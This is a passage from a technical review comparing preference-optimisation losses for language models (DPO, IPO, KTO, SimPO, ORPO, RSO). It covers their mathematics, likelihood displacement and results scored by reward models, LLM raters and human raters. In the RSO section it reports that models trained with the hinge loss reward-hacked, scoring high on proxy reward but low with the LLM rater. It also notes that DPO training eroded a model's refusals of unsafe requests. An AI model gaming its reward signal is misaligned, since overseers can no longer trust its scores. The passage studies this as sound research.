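where odds(y) = p(y)/(1 − p(y)). The first term is SFT on the chosen answer, with the length normalisation that *RainbowPO* (2024) describes as a form of length regularisation. The reason for using odds is that a model still in SFT has not yet adapted to the task, and *ORPO* (2024) argues that a ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected answer too strongly. Suppose the chosen answer has p = 0.8 and the loss calls for a log-ratio of 1. With probabilities, the rejected answer must drop to 0.29. With odds, 0.60 is enough. The two measures converge when p is small, so the choice matters most for text that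 the model finds easy to predict.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

DPO and IPO are purely pairwise. Their losses depend only on the difference between two log-ratios, so an answer has no good or bad score by itself. KTO is pointwise. It raises or lowers the probability of each labelled answer separately, without needing a pair. According to *MR-Align* (2025), a paper on factual accuracy in reasoning models, this separation makes KTO robust to an imbalance between good and bad labels. SLiC and ORPO combine a pairwise comparison term with a pointwise SFT term. SimPO is pairwise, but it compares averages over tokens instead of sums.

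The worked pair illustrates these differences. Its chosen answer has 50 tokens and a log probability of −60 under the reference model, and its rejected answer has 40 tokens and a log probability of −50. The settings are β = 0.1 for DPO, IPO and KTO; z = 0 and both weights 1 for KTO; δ = 1 for SLiC; β = 2 and γ = 1 for SimPO; and λ = 0.1 for ORPO. The KTO figure is the average over the two answers.

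| Loss | Before training | Log-ratios +2 and −3 | Log-ratios −4 and −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| IPO | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| SLiC, hinge term only | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| KTO | 0.500 | 0.438 | 0.444 |
| SimPO | 1.241 | 1.083 | 1.044 |
| ORPO | 1.266 | 1.218 | 1.337 |

Only ORPO clearly penalises the last column, where both answers collapse and its loss ends up higher than before training. Its SFT term causes this increase, and SLiC's would have the same effect if the text it imitates were the chosen answer. In KTO, the chosen answer's fall raises the loss, but the rejected answer's larger fall almost offsets it. SimPO slightly favours this case because the rejected answer is shorter here, so an equal drop in total log probability is a bigger drop per token.

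In the IPO row, the reference model starts with the rejected answer about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one. Closing the log-ratio gap by 5 brings the loss to zero, but the rejected answer is still 148 times as probable. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model with zero IPO loss still ranks the rejected answer higher whenever the reference favours that answer by a log-ratio greater than IPO's target gap. Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants, since a strong penalty for moving away from the reference is meant to preserve some of its preferences.

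### Near-certain labels

Most preference datasets record one choice per pair, so the observed preference is 100% even when a fifth of raters would have disagreed. If 80% of raters prefer one response, three independent raters will still all pick it about half the time.

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, give the general rule for how each loss translates a preference into a gap. The logistic loss recovers the log-odds of the preference, which have no upper limit, whereas the squared loss recovers a straight-line function of it. At β = 0.1, the gaps that minimise the two losses are:

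| Share of raters choosing the answer | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 |

When the preference label is unanimous, DPO therefore drives the rejected answer's probability to zero. Raising β does not prevent this, because an infinite gap divided by any β is still infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate this with two answers that the reference model gives equally often, one of which always wins. The optimal DPO policy gives the winner 100% of the time at every β, while the optimal IPO policy gives it 99% of the time at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10.

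The two losses can also favour different answers. In an example with four possible answers, the first beat the second 99% of the time but lost to the other two, while the fourth beat every rival 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, DPO favoured the first answer because the 99% win dominated its result, while IPO favoured the fourth.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF with a separate reward model is less prone to overfitting on unanimous labels, because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite even when the labels imply infinite ones. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

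The mathematics is sound, but it assumes a model that can set each answer's probability freely and trains until the loss stops falling. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran 18,000 updates on a handful of comparisons. Developers usually make only one or a few passes through a large preference dataset, and stopping early limits the gap with any loss. So the theory predicts the direction of DPO's error, but measuring how much of it appears in a normal run requires an experiment on a language model.

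Agarwal and colleagues offer a second argument for the squared loss. Their bound on the distance between the trained model and the best model for a given loss is tighter when the loss is more curved. The squared loss is equally curved everywhere, but the logistic loss flattens as the gap grows. When β times the gap is 5, its curvature is about 1/38 of what it is at zero, so the remaining error can be large even when the remaining loss is small. The squared loss did better in their small summarisation experiment, but DPO beat IPO in Meng and colleagues' chat comparison. The comparison is difficult partly because the two losses have different best models, so a tighter bound for IPO does not mean that its best model is better.

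When a pair is mislabelled and the model strongly favours the answer marked as rejected, DPO applies nearly its full weight to reversing that preference. KTO's gradient shrinks when the model makes an answer either much more or much less likely than the reference model does, so KTO would largely ignore a "good" answer that is already far less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against noise, though they concede that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard but correctly labelled. Which effect is larger depends on how often the labels are wrong, and that rate can't be derived from theory.

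### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The worked pair showed that DPO's loss allows the chosen answer's probability to fall. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss even encourages this, because it approaches its minimum as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer. They also note that the loss becomes steeper as the rejected answer's probability shrinks. If the chosen answer has probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, a small change in the rejected answer's probability affects the loss four times as much as an equal change in the chosen answer's.

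That argument is incomplete. DPO's gradient is equally large for the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. If a model stored a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer, a step of ordinary gradient descent on one pair would always raise the chosen answer's probability. The fall in that probability must therefore come from answers sharing the same weights.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) explain how DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response, an effect they call likelihood displacement. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a stored vector for that token. A DPO update moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two vectors are similar, their shared part mostly cancels, and the remainder may point in a direction that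 does little to raise the chosen token's probability.

Suppose the vectors had a single coordinate that measured negation, with 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the state by 1 − 2 = −1. The score of "No" then falls by 1 and that of "Never" falls by 2, which widens the gap as intended, but the score of "Yes", the opposite answer, rises by 1.

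Razin and colleagues found this in real models. They first ran SFT on the preferred tokens, then trained on one prompt at a time with single-token answers. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, training to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while variants of "Yes" became more likely. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". The effect also appeared with IPO and without the initial SFT, which fits the theory because all these losses depend on the same gap.

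In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. In their theory, this displacement is worst when the model's internal states for the two answers are most alike, so they scored each pair on this similarity. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

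Cho and colleagues examine two earlier fixes to the loss. One adds SFT on the chosen answer with weight α. At common settings (β = 0.1 and α = 1), the SFT term pushes on the chosen answer at least ten times as hard as the DPO term, so the method risks becoming mostly imitation. At α = 0.1, their plots of the loss show DPO's original problem returning. The other fix, DPOP (DPO-Positive), adds a penalty inside the logistic function when the chosen answer drops below its reference probability. With a penalty weight of 1, the worked pair at −4 and −9 has a loss of 0.644, but lowering the rejected answer to −13 brings the loss back to 0.474 without making the chosen answer more likely.

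Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of the current model's and the reference model's. With an equal mixture, this term can't fall below half the reference probability, however unlikely the model makes the rejected answer. The loss starts at 0.693. It falls to 0.570 when the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers change by +2 and −3 relative to the reference, but rises to 0.872 when they change by −4 and −9. For a dataset with a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that if the loss falls at every step, the chosen answer keeps at least half its reference probability. The optimum still puts all probability on the chosen answer, so Bounded-DPO has the same problem as DPO with unanimous labels.

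A fall in the likelihood of the chosen answer is still not a reliable sign of a worse model. The chosen answer is one phrasing among many, and its probability can drop because the model has learned a better one. Telling whether the model has become worse requires reading or scoring what it now writes.

### Growing length

DPO's log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the same per-token change has a larger effect on a longer answer. Raising each token's log probability by 0.05 adds 5 to the log-ratio of a 100-token answer and 10 to that of a 200-token answer. If the chosen answers in a dataset tend to be longer, the model can easily reduce the loss by favouring longer answers in general.

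Without length normalisation, SimPO would have a different length problem. Every extra token lowers an answer's total log probability, so a long chosen answer starts with a lower score than a short rejected one, and training must inflate the probability of long text to reverse the order. DPO mostly avoids this because it subtracts the reference model's log probability, which is also lower for long answers. Meng and colleagues found that removing the normalisation from SimPO produced longer and worse answers. They also list R-DPO, which adds a term for the difference in length to DPO's formula, weakening the training signal from pairs whose chosen answer is longer.

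How much longer answers become depends on both the loss and how length correlates with preference in the data, so the derivations alone don't predict a fixed amount of growth. When Zhao and colleagues trained SLiC directly on human-judged pairs of answers written by other models, answer length kept growing and never stabilised. Training on ranked samples from the model itself converged reliably, although answers still averaged about 38 words, against 24 for the SFT model. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that DPO without prior SFT made answers much longer, while KTO under the same conditions kept their length roughly constant. Separating the effect of the data from that of the loss takes an experiment that varies the lengths in the pairs while keeping the loss the same.

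### Answers missing from the data

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which the reference model gives equally often, and the dataset compares only A with B. A pairwise loss may fix the ratio of A to B at 3 to 1, but it does not constrain C's share. A model that gives the three answers 50%, 17% and 33% of the time has the same loss as one that gives them 3%, 1% and 96%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove this for IPO with a similar example. The original objective would distinguish the two models, because their KL divergences from the reference are 0.09 and 0.91. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes more generally that DPO and IPO control the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not how far either probability moves from the reference.

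The dataset lacks what is technically called coverage. Raheja and Pochhi define global coverage as a limit on how much more probable an answer can be under any possible model than in the data. Possible models include one that writes only nonsense, so no realistic dataset comes close to global coverage. Partial coverage applies the limit only to the best model.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO and IPO need global coverage for a guarantee on the objective, even if they fit the preferences in the dataset well. Online RLHF needs less coverage because its KL penalty applies to answers the model generates, and the penalty becomes very large if probability moves to answers the reference model would never generate. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes this weaker requirement as local coverage. It also discusses a hybrid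 that keeps the offline DPO loss and measures the KL penalty on fresh samples.

Agarwal and colleagues reach a milder conclusion for offline methods. They assume that the model's errors on the best model's answers are at most a constant multiple of its errors on the dataset's answers. This can hold even if the dataset lacks many answers, as long as similar answers share features and the model generalises between them. They also assume that some model in the class fits the preferences exactly and that log probabilities stay within a fixed range, which rules out the worst failures by assumption.

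Their framework also shows the effect of dropping the reference model from a loss. With the reference in the loss, the ideal model multiplies the reference probability by a factor that depends on reward. Without it, the ideal model depends on reward alone, and only the starting weights and a short training run help preserve the reference's fluency and plausibility. Agarwal and colleagues measured a small but consistent drop in summarisation quality when they removed the reference. SimPO's length normalisation falls outside their theory, so this result does not directly apply to SimPO.

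Another option is to make the offline method more cautious. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several models with a DPO-like loss on separate parts of the dataset. They combine the models so that an answer does well only if all of them favour it, which limits the effect of one model overrating an answer by accident. Their guarantee requires the data to cover a single good model instead of all models, but it applies to the tabular case, in which the method learns each answer's probability separately.

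The negative results are worst-case and show only that DPO fails for some combination of dataset and reward. They do not show how often ordinary datasets are that bad, or whether a pretrained model's ability to generalise fills most of the gaps. Measuring this requires training with the same loss and prompts while changing which answers the pairs contain.

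## One experiment scored by reward models, an LLM and people

Liu and colleagues tested RSO in 2023 by training one small model with three losses on preference pairs from three sources. They scored all the trained models with two reward models and an LLM rater, and had people rate some of them. The models are obsolete, but the study still shows how far four kinds of scorer can disagree about one family of methods.

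### Three losses and three sources of pairs

Liu and colleagues started from T5-large, a Google language model with 770 million parameters. They fine-tuned it separately for two tasks, summarising the Reddit posts in TL;DR and replying in dialogues from the helpful part of Anthropic's dataset. For each task, they trained the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL to predict the human choices in the dataset and used it as the reward model.

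Human pairs came from the dataset itself, in which people had compared answers written by other models. For SFT pairs, the SFT model wrote eight answers to each prompt and the reward model labelled pairs of them. For RSO pairs, the SFT model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, RSO's acceptance rule selected eight, and the reward model labelled pairs of those eight.

The losses were DPO's logistic loss, SLiC's hinge loss, and a hybrid that applies the hinge loss to DPO's log-ratios and therefore uses a reference model, unlike SLiC's loss. Training with the logistic loss on human pairs is ordinary DPO, while training with it on RSO pairs is the version of RSO that Liu and colleagues later tried on a larger model.

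RAFT and ReST served as simplified imitation baselines. Each ran for one round to match RSO, although RAFT's developers had needed at least ten rounds for the reward to level off. ReST kept every answer that scored above 0.7 and never raised that threshold.

The SLiC loss differed from the published one too. Zhao and colleagues used a target lead of 1 in log probability, which makes the chosen answer 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. Liu and colleagues raised the target to 20, which makes it nearly 500 million times as likely. They also dropped SLiC's imitation term, because varying its weight between 0 and 500 changed the LLM rater's win rate by only half a point. Such a small effect is odd, because a weight of 500 should have made the loss almost pure imitation, unless their code scaled the term differently.

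### Scores from three models

The three automatic scorers all compared the trained model's answer with the answer in the dataset. For TL;DR, that was the summary by the post's author, and for dialogue it was the reply that people had preferred.

The proxy reward came from the T5-XXL model that had labelled the training pairs. The gold reward came from PaLM 2-S, a newer Google model trained on the same human choices. It agreed with held-out human choices slightly more often than the proxy did, 76% against 73% on summaries and 70.2% against 69.8% on dialogue. The LLM rater was PaLM 2-L, which was not trained on these choices but was given a few examples in its prompt. It judged each comparison eight times, four of them with the answers in reverse order, and a win or loss counted only if the average of the eight verdicts was clear enough.

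The table gives each model's win rate in per cent.

| Loss and pairs | Summaries: proxy | Summaries: gold | Summaries: LLM | Dialogue: proxy | Dialogue: gold | Dialogue: LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 74.8 | 68.5 | 53.8 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| ReST | 49.0 | 46.2 | 34.4 | 43.5 | 30.3 | 15.6 |
| Logistic, human pairs (DPO) | 84.4 | 76.1 | 67.7 | 51.6 | 36.1 | 24.0 |
| Logistic, SFT pairs | 88.6 | 78.1 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
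| Logistic, RSO pairs (RSO) | 92.4 | 82.2 | 71.9 | 86.9 | 59.2 | 41.0 |
| Hinge, human pairs | 86.9 | 79.8 | 60.5 | 36.0 | 27.6 | 15.7 |
| Hinge, SFT pairs | 90.2 | 80.2 | 67.3 | 80.8 | 54.6 | 30.7 |
| Hinge, RSO pairs | 93.4 | 84.4 | 69.3 | 82.2 | 55.2 | 32.6 |
| Hybrid, human pairs | 83.9 | 76.4 | 66.6 | 49.6 | 37.2 | 22.9 |
| Hybrid, SFT pairs | 88.0 | 76.6 | 68.5 | 82.4 | 56.6 | 36.0 |
| Hybrid, RSO pairs | 92.8 | 83.5 | 70.8 | 84.4 | 57.8 | 38.6 |

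Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. *LiPO* (2024) repeated much of the set-up, with T5-large, the same two tasks and a similar PaLM 2 rater, and gives 95% intervals of about ±1.1 points for the LLM win rates on summaries and ±1 on dialogue. Two models therefore need to differ by roughly 1.5 points to exceed the noise from the choice of test prompts, and variation between training runs adds more. Liu and colleagues' own figures vary by a similar amount. A second table in their paper gives the logistic loss on SFT pairs 68.5% for summaries instead of 69.0%, with an identical proxy reward.

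### How the task changed the ranking

The LLM rater scored RAFT 14 points below DPO on summaries but level with it on dialogue, where both reward models scored RAFT higher. RSO led on both tasks. A reader who saw only the dialogue results might conclude that learning from rejected answers has no advantage over imitating the best ones.

RAFT imitated the SFT model's own samples, while DPO learned from text that other models had written, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of the loss. When the logistic loss was trained on SFT pairs, which come from the same model as RAFT's samples, it beat RAFT by about 15 points on both tasks. DPO's trouble on dialogue therefore seems to have come from the human pairs rather than its loss.

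RSO's selection step accounts for only part of its gain over training on human pairs. On dialogue, switching from human pairs to SFT pairs raised the LLM win rate by 15.6 points, and the selection step added another 1.4. On summaries, the switch added 1.3 points and the selection step 2.8. The switch changes several things at once, since the SFT model replaces the other writers, the reward model replaces the human judges, and the prompts come from the SFT dataset. The selection step is the cleaner test of rejection sampling, and its benefit was modest on both tasks.

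A simpler selection rule, the tournament, did nearly as well as RSO on summaries. The reward model compares answers two at a time, then compares the winners until one is left, so better answers appear in more pairs. A tournament among 64 SFT samples reached 71.1% with the LLM rater, against 71.9% for RSO, a difference within the noise. RSO is arguably more efficient because it used 4 pairs per prompt, while the tournament produced 63. Sampling and ranking took less than 10% of RSO's total training time.

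The tuning may also have favoured RSO. Liu and colleagues tested three values for the strength of the loss on RSO pairs for summaries, then used the best, 0.05, as the default throughout. DPO on human pairs might have done better with another value, particularly on dialogue, where they did not tune this setting.

### Reward gains that shrank with the LLM rater

RSO beat DPO on all three automatic scorers. Its lead by proxy reward was about twice its lead by the LLM rater on both tasks. On summaries, RSO led by 8.0 points by proxy reward, 6.1 by gold reward and 4.1 by the LLM rater. On dialogue, the leads were 35.3, 23.0 and 17.0 points.

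Some of that came from the experiment's design. RSO, unlike DPO, was trained on the proxy's labels, so the proxy was scoring a model it had helped train. Liu and colleagues also selected the checkpoint with the highest proxy win rate from each training run. They added the LLM rater because they expected reward models to overrate models trained this way.

On summaries, the hinge loss scored higher than both other losses on proxy reward, whichever pairs it trained on, but lower than both with the LLM rater. When trained on human pairs, it scored 2.6 points above DPO on proxy reward and 7.2 points below it with the LLM rater. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking.

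The hinge loss also ranked first under the gold reward with all three kinds of pairs, which complicates that diagnosis. The gold model was larger than the proxy and came from the same PaLM 2 family as the LLM rater, but it was trained on the same human choices as the proxy. If those choices contain a misleading pattern, such as a link between length and preference, both reward models could learn it, and the trained model could exploit it to score higher on both.

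Another possibility is that the LLM rater was wrong. Its standard came from the examples in its prompt. Two of the five summary examples praise a concise summary, while all three dialogue examples favour the fuller reply, including one that lists risotto among sweet curries. None of the scores adjusts for length, so a loss that produced longer summaries could have scored higher with reward models trained on human choices and lower with this rater. Human ratings of the hinge models could have shown whether the LLM rater was wrong, but Liu and colleagues did not collect any.

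The logistic and hybrid losses, which both use the reference model, gave much closer results. Liu and colleagues conclude that they perform alike, and *LiPO* reports nearly equal results on summaries, with 67.1% for the logistic loss and 67.2% for the hybrid. On dialogue, the LLM rater preferred the logistic loss with every source of pairs, and *LiPO* reports the same order, with 44.8% for the logistic loss and 42.1% for the hybrid. Close results are to be expected mathematically, since *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO, IPO and SLiC as members of one family that differ only in the convex function they use.

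### The human ratings

Liu and colleagues recruited 47 raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each task showed one post or dialogue with three answers, each from a different model. The models were trained with the same loss, one on human pairs, one on SFT pairs and one on RSO pairs. The raters did not know which model wrote which answer. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 and picked the best, or said they had no preference. Three raters judged each task, and the choice was decided by majority vote.

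| Loss and pairs | Summaries: chosen as best | Summaries: quality | Dialogue: chosen as best | Dialogue: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, human pairs (DPO) | 21% | 3.84 | 15% | 3.04 |
| Logistic, SFT pairs | 10% | 3.74 | 22% | 3.21 |
| Logistic, RSO pairs (RSO) | 48% | 4.02 | 31% | 3.37 |
| Hybrid, human pairs | 21% | 3.80 | 13% | 3.33 |
| Hybrid, SFT pairs | 11% | 3.68 | 22% | 3.56 |
| Hybrid, RSO pairs | 46% | 3.97 | 33% | 3.60 |

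People ranked RSO pairs first in all four comparisons, as the models did. On dialogue, the human and model rankings also matched for second and third place.

On summaries, people reversed the order of the lower two. Moving from human pairs to SFT pairs raised the logistic model's proxy win rate by 4.3 points, its gold win rate by about 2 and its LLM win rate by 1.3. But the share of tasks on which people chose it as best fell from 21% to 10%. The gain shrank as the scorer became more independent of the training signal, and with people it became a loss. Over-optimisation of the reward model would produce this pattern, but so could more ordinary causes.

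The LLM rater's 1.3-point preference is within the noise, so the LLM and the people may not really disagree. The LLM also compared each model's summaries with the original author's, while people compared the three models with each other, and these comparisons need not rank the models in the same order.

Asking raters to pick the best of three is also a bad way to measure which model comes second. Suppose the SFT-pairs model writes in the same style as RSO, only slightly worse, and raters prefer that style on half the posts and DPO's on the other half. RSO and DPO would each get 50% of the choices, and the SFT-pairs model would never be chosen, although it would tie with DPO in a direct comparison. Something like this is plausible because the RSO and SFT-pairs models both learned from the SFT model's samples, labelled by the same reward model.

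The quality scores don't have this problem, because raters scored every answer. The SFT-pairs model also scored below DPO, by 0.10 points with the logistic loss and 0.12 with the hybrid. People probably did like DPO's summaries a little more, but by much less than the two-to-one vote suggests. *LiPO* used the same human task to compare the logistic loss with two losses that learn from whole ranked lists, and found a similar mismatch on summaries. The logistic loss got more votes than one of the list losses (19% to 16%) but a lower quality score (3.63 to 3.67).

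The percentages may also rest on few tasks. The median rater completed 16. If the mean was similar, 47 raters, with three rating each task, covered about 250 tasks, or about 60 for each of the four comparisons. DPO's 21% against 10% would then be about 13 choices to 6, a gap that could easily be due to chance. RSO's 48% would be about 29 choices, so its lead is less likely to be chance. But a few workers often do most of the tasks on Mechanical Turk, so the real total may be several times higher, in which case chance would be an unlikely explanation for either gap.

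The quality scores can't be used to rank the losses, because people never saw answers from two losses side by side. On dialogue, the hybrid loss on human pairs scored 3.33, almost as high as RSO's 3.37, although the LLM rater gave the hybrid loss 22.9% and RSO 41.0%. Different raters or harder prompts could explain this mismatch just as well as a real disagreement about quality.

People did not rate RAFT, ReST or the original hinge loss, so the only evidence that RSO beats them is the three models' scores. This matters more for the hinge loss, on which the models' scores conflicted, than for ReST, which was last or nearly last by almost every measure.

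The raters were often choosing between poor answers. In one sample dialogue, a user asks for the fastest way to post a letter, after explaining that they do not mean email. The SFT model's reply describes how to send an email. The DPO model's reply repeatedly advises the user to ask for a tracking number. RSO's reply recommends first-class mail, which is coherent but not the fastest option. Preferences between answers like these may depend mostly on repetition and irrelevance, which are rare faults in current models.

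### A larger model and a new task

To see whether the results depended on model size, Liu and colleagues repeated the logistic-loss comparison with T5-XXL as the model in training, and scored it by proxy reward and the LLM rater. The LLM win rates were:

| Pairs | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs (DPO) | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| SFT pairs | 85.7% | 66.8% |
| RSO pairs (RSO) | 86.0% | 70.3% |

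On summaries, RSO's lead over DPO shrank from 4.1 points to 1.0, which is no longer distinguishable from noise. The test may have become too easy, since RSO scored 98.3% on the proxy. On dialogue, the lead held at 17.5 points, and 14 of those again came from the move to SFT pairs. The selection step added the other 3.5, more than it had with the small model. Liu and colleagues report the dialogue lead as a 33.1% improvement, relative to DPO's score of 52.8%.

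The other extension tested transfer from Reddit posts to news. The models started from the TL;DR version of T5-large, and their training included no news summaries or human preferences about news. The LLM rater scored the logistic loss at 37.4% with human pairs, 38.6% with SFT pairs and 39.7% with RSO pairs. The hybrid gained more, scoring 33.9%, 40.6% and 42.2% with the same three kinds of pairs.

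This comparison was slightly uneven because the SFT and RSO pairs were answers to news articles, labelled by the Reddit-trained reward model, while the human pairs were all about Reddit posts. Training on news articles may account for part of the gain. It can't explain why the logistic model's proxy win rate rose by 6.7 points and its LLM win rate by 1.1 points from SFT to RSO pairs, since both sets used news articles.

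The proxy and LLM results conflicted again for the hinge loss, which had the highest proxy win rate with every source of pairs but the lowest LLM win rate. On RSO pairs, the rates were 71.6% and 35.5% respectively. The pattern on Reddit summaries was therefore not specific to that test set, although both results relied on the same proxy and the same rater model.

### Later evidence on the sampling argument

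RSO is based on the argument that training pairs should come from the best model for the objective. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), likewise presents it as a remedy for the mismatch between the model and its data. At least on dialogue, Liu and colleagues' results better fit the weaker claim that pairs should come from a model close to the one being trained.

If the weaker claim is right, RSO's advantage should shrink when DPO's pairs already come from a similar model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) tested RSO in that situation. It used a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-style model on Anthropic's helpful dialogues, and the same kind of model generated the pairs for DPO. A separate 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels and scores. The average gold reward was 0.27 for the SFT model, 2.15 for DPO and 2.25 for RSO. On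 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred RSO 36 times and DPO 30 times, with 34 ties.

RSO's lead there was much smaller than the 17 points in the original dialogue test, and may be partly due to length, since its answers were 14% longer than DPO's. The comparison was also harder for RSO because DPO's best checkpoint was chosen using the gold model, which made the baseline stronger, and because β was 0.1 instead of 0.5, which put the target further from the SFT model.

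Few SFT samples pass the acceptance test at a small β, so *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a multi-step version of RSO. It starts with a mild target, trains a model towards it, samples from that model to reach a stronger target, and repeats. This raised the gold reward to 2.59 without making answers longer than DPO's. GPT-4 preferred it to DPO by 37 wins to 24 on 100 prompts, which are too few to be very confident in the difference.

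Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) challenge the original argument more directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained T5 models of the same 770-million-parameter size with the IPO loss, on tasks that included TL;DR and Anthropic's helpful dialogues. In one test, they took pairs from models that online training had already made much better and labelled them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model, so pairs from a strong model are not always good training data. Pairs generated close to the SFT model did help.

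RSO can succeed despite this because it samples all of its candidate responses from the SFT model, so its preference pairs stay close to that model's output distribution.

Developers still build DPO pairs from scored samples. *RS-DPO* (2024) applied a version of this method to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. *Ada-RS* (2026) uses rejection sampling to teach models when extended reasoning is worthwhile. It draws equal numbers of answers with and without reasoning, accepts pairs according to their rewards, and adds an imitation term to the DPO loss to keep training stable.

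## Controlled comparisons on chat and summarisation

The RSO experiment compared three losses on the same small models, but most newer losses have been compared with others only in the papers that introduced them. A recent example, *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026), reports consistent gains over DPO and other strong baselines on AlpacaEval 2, on Anthropic's dialogues and on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that an LLM rater grades out of 10. Readers can't rank the losses by comparing scores across such papers, because the papers differ in much more than the loss.

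### Why results from separate papers can't be pooled

Changing the base model can move a score by more than changing the loss. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) trained two base models of similar size with IPO on the same data. Llama 3.1 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.2% on AlpacaEval 2, and Mistral 7B reached 24.5%. The SFT data matters about as much. With DPO, Llama 3.1 8B scored 26.8% after SFT on UltraChat, a large set of synthetic dialogues, but 23.4% after SFT on UltraFeedback's preferred answers, although the tuning also differed slightly. By comparison, the four best losses on Llama 3.1 8B were within 1.5 points of each other.

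Results also vary with the rater. In the RSO experiment, the same RAFT model won 58%, 40% or 25% of its dialogue comparisons, depending on which of three models scored them.

Tuning effort is harder for readers to see. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) write that researchers commonly search widely for the best settings for their new method but run the baseline at its defaults. They used about 86,000 GPU-hours to train Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium at many settings with each of DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length. The training pairs and test prompts, all about safety and helpfulness, came from different datasets. A reward model scored the answers.

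With each method at its best setting, SimPO won on 51.1% of prompts and DPO won on 47.5%. When Ahrabian and colleagues instead compared runs at the 75th percentile of each method's settings, DPO's share fell to 44.3%. Many DPO runs had barely improved on the SFT model, so a researcher who tries only a few settings will probably underestimate what DPO can do. For a developer who can do only a few runs, DPO's sensitivity to its settings is a drawback even if its best run is as good as SimPO's.

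Saeidi, Verma and Baral (2024) made an early attempt at a neutral comparison in *Insights into Alignment*. They trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and adds an SFT term, and tested the models on 13 benchmarks. When training started from an SFT model, KTO did best on every group of tasks except MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When it started from an instruction-tuned model, IPO led on MT-Bench with 7.60, against 7.51 for both DPO and KTO and 7.08 for CPO.

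Gorbatovski and colleagues object that this study used one model size and a fixed β. The study's results also suggest a tuning problem, because all four methods scored best on MT-Bench with between 1,000 and 10,000 of the roughly 63,000 training pairs. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that these methods need little data, but the models may have got worse with more data because they were trained too aggressively.

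### Eight losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues gave eight losses the same starting model, the same pairs and a search over both β and the learning rate. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise here, because ORPO ran without its SFT term. The other four push each answer's score separately. In the earlier notation, where s is an answer's log-ratio to the reference model, they are:

APO-Zero loss = −σ(β × s(chosen)) + σ(β × s(rejected))

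NCA loss = −log σ(β × s(chosen)) − ½ log σ(−β × s(chosen)) − ½ log σ(−β × s(rejected))

Cal-DPO loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) + (s(chosen) − 1/(2β))² + (s(rejected) + 1/(2β))²

ASFT loss = −log σ(β × log odds(chosen)) − log σ(−β × log odds(rejected))

Cal-DPO contains a pairwise term, but its squared terms outweigh it at β = 0.0003, the best value for Llama 3.1 8B, where they pull the log-ratios towards +1,667 and −1,667. The study does not include KTO, the best-known pointwise loss. APO-Zero is a fairly close substitute, since it differs only by a constant from KTO with equal weights and the reference point z fixed at zero.

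For chat, the base models were trained with SFT on 207,865 UltraChat dialogues and then with preference optimisation on 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs. Each loss was tested with at least six values of β and usually three or four learning rates. For summarisation, Llama 3.2 3B was trained on TL;DR instead. The runs for the Llama and Mistral models took about 651 GPU-days.

### Summaries were too easy to separate the losses

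GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with reference summaries for 500 Reddit posts. The SFT model won 35.6% of the comparisons. Training with seven of the eight loss functions raised the win rate to between 90.2% (ORPO) and 92.6% (APO-Zero), with DPO at 91.2%. With 500 posts, a win rate near 91% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points, so these results don't reliably rank the seven. The eighth, ASFT, was a little lower at 87.2%.

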